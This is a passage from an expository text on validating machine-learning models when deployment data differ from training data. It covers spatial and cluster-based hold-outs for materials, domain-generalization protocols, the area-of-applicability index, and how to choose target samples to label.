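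These simulations gave every field at least a small chance of selection. Zaytar and colleagues also applied the methods to a Kenyan dataset collected from the roadside with helmet-mounted cameras. The true macro-F1 for the region is unknown, but the estimates were 0.93 with random folds, 0.76 with blocks and 0.61 with the doubly robust method. The last estimate is based on an effective sample size of 20 out of 2,478 labels, and its 95% interval is 0.34 to 0.82.

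A developer can also combine the two approaches by using spatial folds and then weighting the results to match the target's distances and other conditions. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) found that this made the estimates much more reliable in simulations and a case study.

### Holding out families of materials

Materials scientists have a similar problem because their datasets often contain many small variations on a few successful compounds. For example, the cuprates are a family of copper-based materials that superconduct at unusually high temperatures. If one cuprate is in the training data, a model can predict the properties of the others by looking up the most similar compound, but this does not help it discover a new family.

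Meredig, Antono and colleagues (2018) introduced leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation to test how well a model predicts materials unlike those in its training data. The developer puts all inputs on the same scale and divides the materials into k clusters with the k-means algorithm. Each cluster in turn serves as the validation set for a model trained on the others. The developer repeats this for every k from 2 to 10 and reports the median result.

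The table gives the median correlation between predicted and measured values, first for random folds and then for held-out clusters. The nearest-neighbour model copies the value of the most similar training material.

| Property | Random forest | Nearest neighbour | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting temperature | 0.87 → 0.30 | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.76 → 0.30 |
| Thermoelectric performance | 0.52 → 0.23 | 0.45 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.10 |
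| Fatigue strength of steel | 0.99 → 0.24 | 0.96 → 0.05 | 0.98 → −0.41 |

For superconductors, the random forest does slightly better than the nearest-neighbour model with random folds but worse on held-out clusters. For steel, the linear model beats the nearest-neighbour model with random folds but loses to it on held-out clusters. These reversals are uncertain, especially for steel, where the results varied widely with k.

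The result also depends on how the developer forms the clusters. *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation* (2022) points out that describing the same materials differently produces different clusters, and that k-means starts from random centres. If one cluster holds 90% of the materials, leaving it out mostly tests how well the model learns from the remaining 10%. In *Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors* (2022), accuracy varied much more between held-out clusters than between random folds, so an average over clusters can hide large differences.

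Citrine Informatics, the materials-software company that employed several of the method's developers, still recommends the method. *Citrine Informatics* (2026) warns that random folds can overestimate performance in a real search for new materials.

#### Many "new" materials were not new to the model

A held-out group can also be too easy. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests on three large databases of calculated material properties. Each test held out every material with a certain feature, such as a chemical element or a type of crystal symmetry. Researchers often call such tests out-of-distribution.

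Most of the held-out elements were easy to predict. On one database, a graph neural network called ALIGNN predicted formation energy with an R² above 0.95 for 85% of them, and boosted trees did so for 68%. The models described each element by properties such as its electronegativity, so an element missing from the training data could still resemble elements in it.

To see which tests required extrapolation, Li and colleagues projected each model's description of the materials onto two dimensions and measured the density of training data around each test material. When they held out all materials with five or more elements, 92% of the test materials lay in regions well covered by the training data. When they held out oxygen, 87% lay outside such regions, and R² for those materials was close to zero. The measure is imperfect, since prediction errors were small for some materials in sparsely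 covered regions.

On the hardest tests, ordinary validation was a poor guide for choosing a model. The random forest was the least accurate of five models on a random split of one database, but ranked first or second when the held-out element was hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen. More training data could also increase the error. On the largest database, as the number of hydrogen-free training materials grew from 10,000 to a million, the error on other hydrogen-free materials kept falling, but the error on materials with hydrogen grew fivefold.

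Predictions were sometimes more reliable for ranking compounds than for estimating their energies. ALIGNN systematically overestimated the energies of compounds with hydrogen or oxygen, but the correlation between its predictions and the true values was about 0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen, so a chemist could still have used them to rank compounds.

### Later periods and whole domains

If a developer will use a model on future data, the natural validation set is the latest labelled period. For the air-quality sensor that Lawal and colleagues studied, the developer could have trained on readings up to October and validated on November. This split would reveal gradual sensor drift, but a cold winter could still bring conditions absent from the November data.

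Data may also come from several domains, such as hospitals, or photographs and sketches of the same objects. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a set of image-classification tests in which a model learns from several domains and has to work in another. They compared three rules for choosing hyperparameters:

- Training-domain validation scores each model on held-out examples from all the training domains together.
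- Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each training domain in turn, averages the scores, and retrains on all the domains with the best settings.
- Test-domain validation uses labelled examples from the target domain. To limit this advantage, the researchers scored only the final version of each model and did not allow early stopping.

Training-domain validation generally chose better models than leaving out a domain, even though leaving out a domain is closer to the real task. One likely reason is that few domains were available. With three training domains, leaving one out means each validation model learns from only two, and the best settings for two may not be best for three. Choosing with target labels gave better results than either method, by about two percentage points for ordinary training. With careful tuning, none of the algorithms designed for new domains beat ordinary training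 by much. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that such an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

In 2024, Yu, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that the protocol leaks information about the target domain in two ways. Models usually start from a network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, which may resemble the target domain, and test-domain validation uses target labels directly. They recommended starting from random weights or from networks trained without labels, and testing on several target domains. Separately, Teney and colleagues found that target accuracy can fall as source accuracy rises, which weakens the case for training-domain validation.

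### The area of applicability

Even with a well-chosen split, a validation score measures performance only on the kinds of input held out. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, propose marking the "area of applicability", the set of inputs to which the validation score applies.

The developer first puts the inputs on a common scale and gives more weight to those that matter most to the model. For each new input, the developer then finds the distance d to the nearest training point and divides it by the average distance between training points, d̄. The result is the dissimilarity index:

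DI = d/d̄.

To set a threshold, the developer calculates the same index for each training point, using the nearest point in another fold. *waywiser* (2023), a description of software for assessing spatial models, gives the usual threshold as the 75th percentile of these values plus 1.5 times the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.2 and 0.4, the threshold is 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.7, so a new input with an index of 0.9 is outside the area.

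The developer then reports the validation score only for inputs inside the area of applicability and gives no score for the rest, much as weighted conformal prediction abstains. The area depends on the folds. Random folds put validation points close to training points, which gives a good score for a small area. Folds that separate them more usually give a worse score for a larger area. When Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer predicted biomass outside the sampled region, cross-validation agreed better with the true error within the area of applicability than it did overall.

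Suppose all the old concrete in the two-region example falls outside the area. The developer can report that the new model has an error of 8% on the 60% of target specimens that are young, and that its error on the other 40% is unknown. This is enough to choose the new model for young concrete, but not for the whole target.

The index uses only the nearest training point, so a few old specimens can bring much of the old concrete inside the area, even though a model can learn little from so few. The index also cannot detect a conditional shift. Its threshold is a conventional cutoff for unusual values and does not limit the error on either side.

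### What a few target labels are worth

A random sample of labelled target data avoids most of these difficulties. If a model is wrong on 20% of target specimens, its measured error on a random sample of 300 has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. This holds for any shift between the training and target data, and the developer doesn't need to estimate a density ratio or choose a distance.

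Target labels are also an efficient way to compare models. In the two-region example, the new model's target error is 8.8 points higher than the old model's. The table shows the standard error of this difference, assuming that the developer scores both models on the same specimens and that the models' mistakes are independent within each region.

| Validation data | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
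| 500 source specimens, with known weights | 8.7 |
| 37 random target specimens | 8.7 |
| 300 random target specimens | 3.0 |
| 4,100 source specimens, with known weights | 3.0 |

About 144 target labels are enough to make the difference twice its standard error, compared with nearly 2,000 weighted source specimens.

Labels can still be hard to get. *Europe-wide maps of biomass density based on satellite remote sensing data* reports that countries measure forests in different ways and restrict access to most of the data. The mapmakers had no reference measurements of below-ground biomass, so they could not validate their maps of it.

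#### Which points to label

The simplest rule is to choose target inputs at random. More generally, Wadoux and colleagues explain that every target input must have a nonzero chance of being selected, and that the developer must know this chance for each input selected. If old specimens are twice as likely to enter the sample as young ones, each old specimen gets half the weight of a young one in the average.

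Stratified sampling divides the target into groups, such as young and old concrete, and draws at random within each. This guarantees enough old specimens for a separate score, but improves the overall comparison only slightly. If the 300 labels in the example go to 180 young and 120 old specimens, the standard error falls from 3.05 to 2.95 points.

The developer can reduce the number of new labels much further by using the source data where they are plentiful. The original 500 validation specimens already include about 490 young ones. If young concrete behaves the same way in the source and the target, labeling about 70 randomly chosen old target specimens makes the comparison as precise as labeling 300 specimens spread over the whole target. The developer should still label some young target specimens, because a conditional shift in that region would otherwise go unnoticed.

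The points that most improve a model are often poor for validating it. Meredig and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model repeatedly selected the material it was most uncertain about. It found the high-temperature superconductors in fewer measurements than an unguided search. But the error on such materials is a poor guide to the error on ordinary ones, so the developer needs a separate random sample to score the model. A developer with many candidate models should also set aside part of that sample and not use it to choose among them, for the same reason that developers keep a test set.

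### A region that nobody has sampled

When the target region has no labels, the developer has to validate on a different held-out region and assume that the model would fail in both for the same reasons. That assumption can be wrong. For example, a developer with no data on fluorine might hold out chlorine, which belongs to the same chemical family. In the materials tests by Li and colleagues, ALIGNN had an R² above 0.96 on held-out chlorine, but fluorine was among the worst elements, with negative R² values.

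Holding out several regions tests the model more broadly. If the model does well in some regions and badly in others, the developer at least learns that its average score is a poor forecast of how it will do in a new one. Consistently good results are more encouraging, but they all come from regions that someone was able to sample.

The concrete-strength example has the same limit. The model that uses the logarithm of age was trained on specimens younger than 28 days and passed the test on 28-day specimens. If this concrete stopped gaining strength at 28 days, the model's prediction for 90 days would be 14 MPa too high, and no split of the data up to 28 days could reveal the error.
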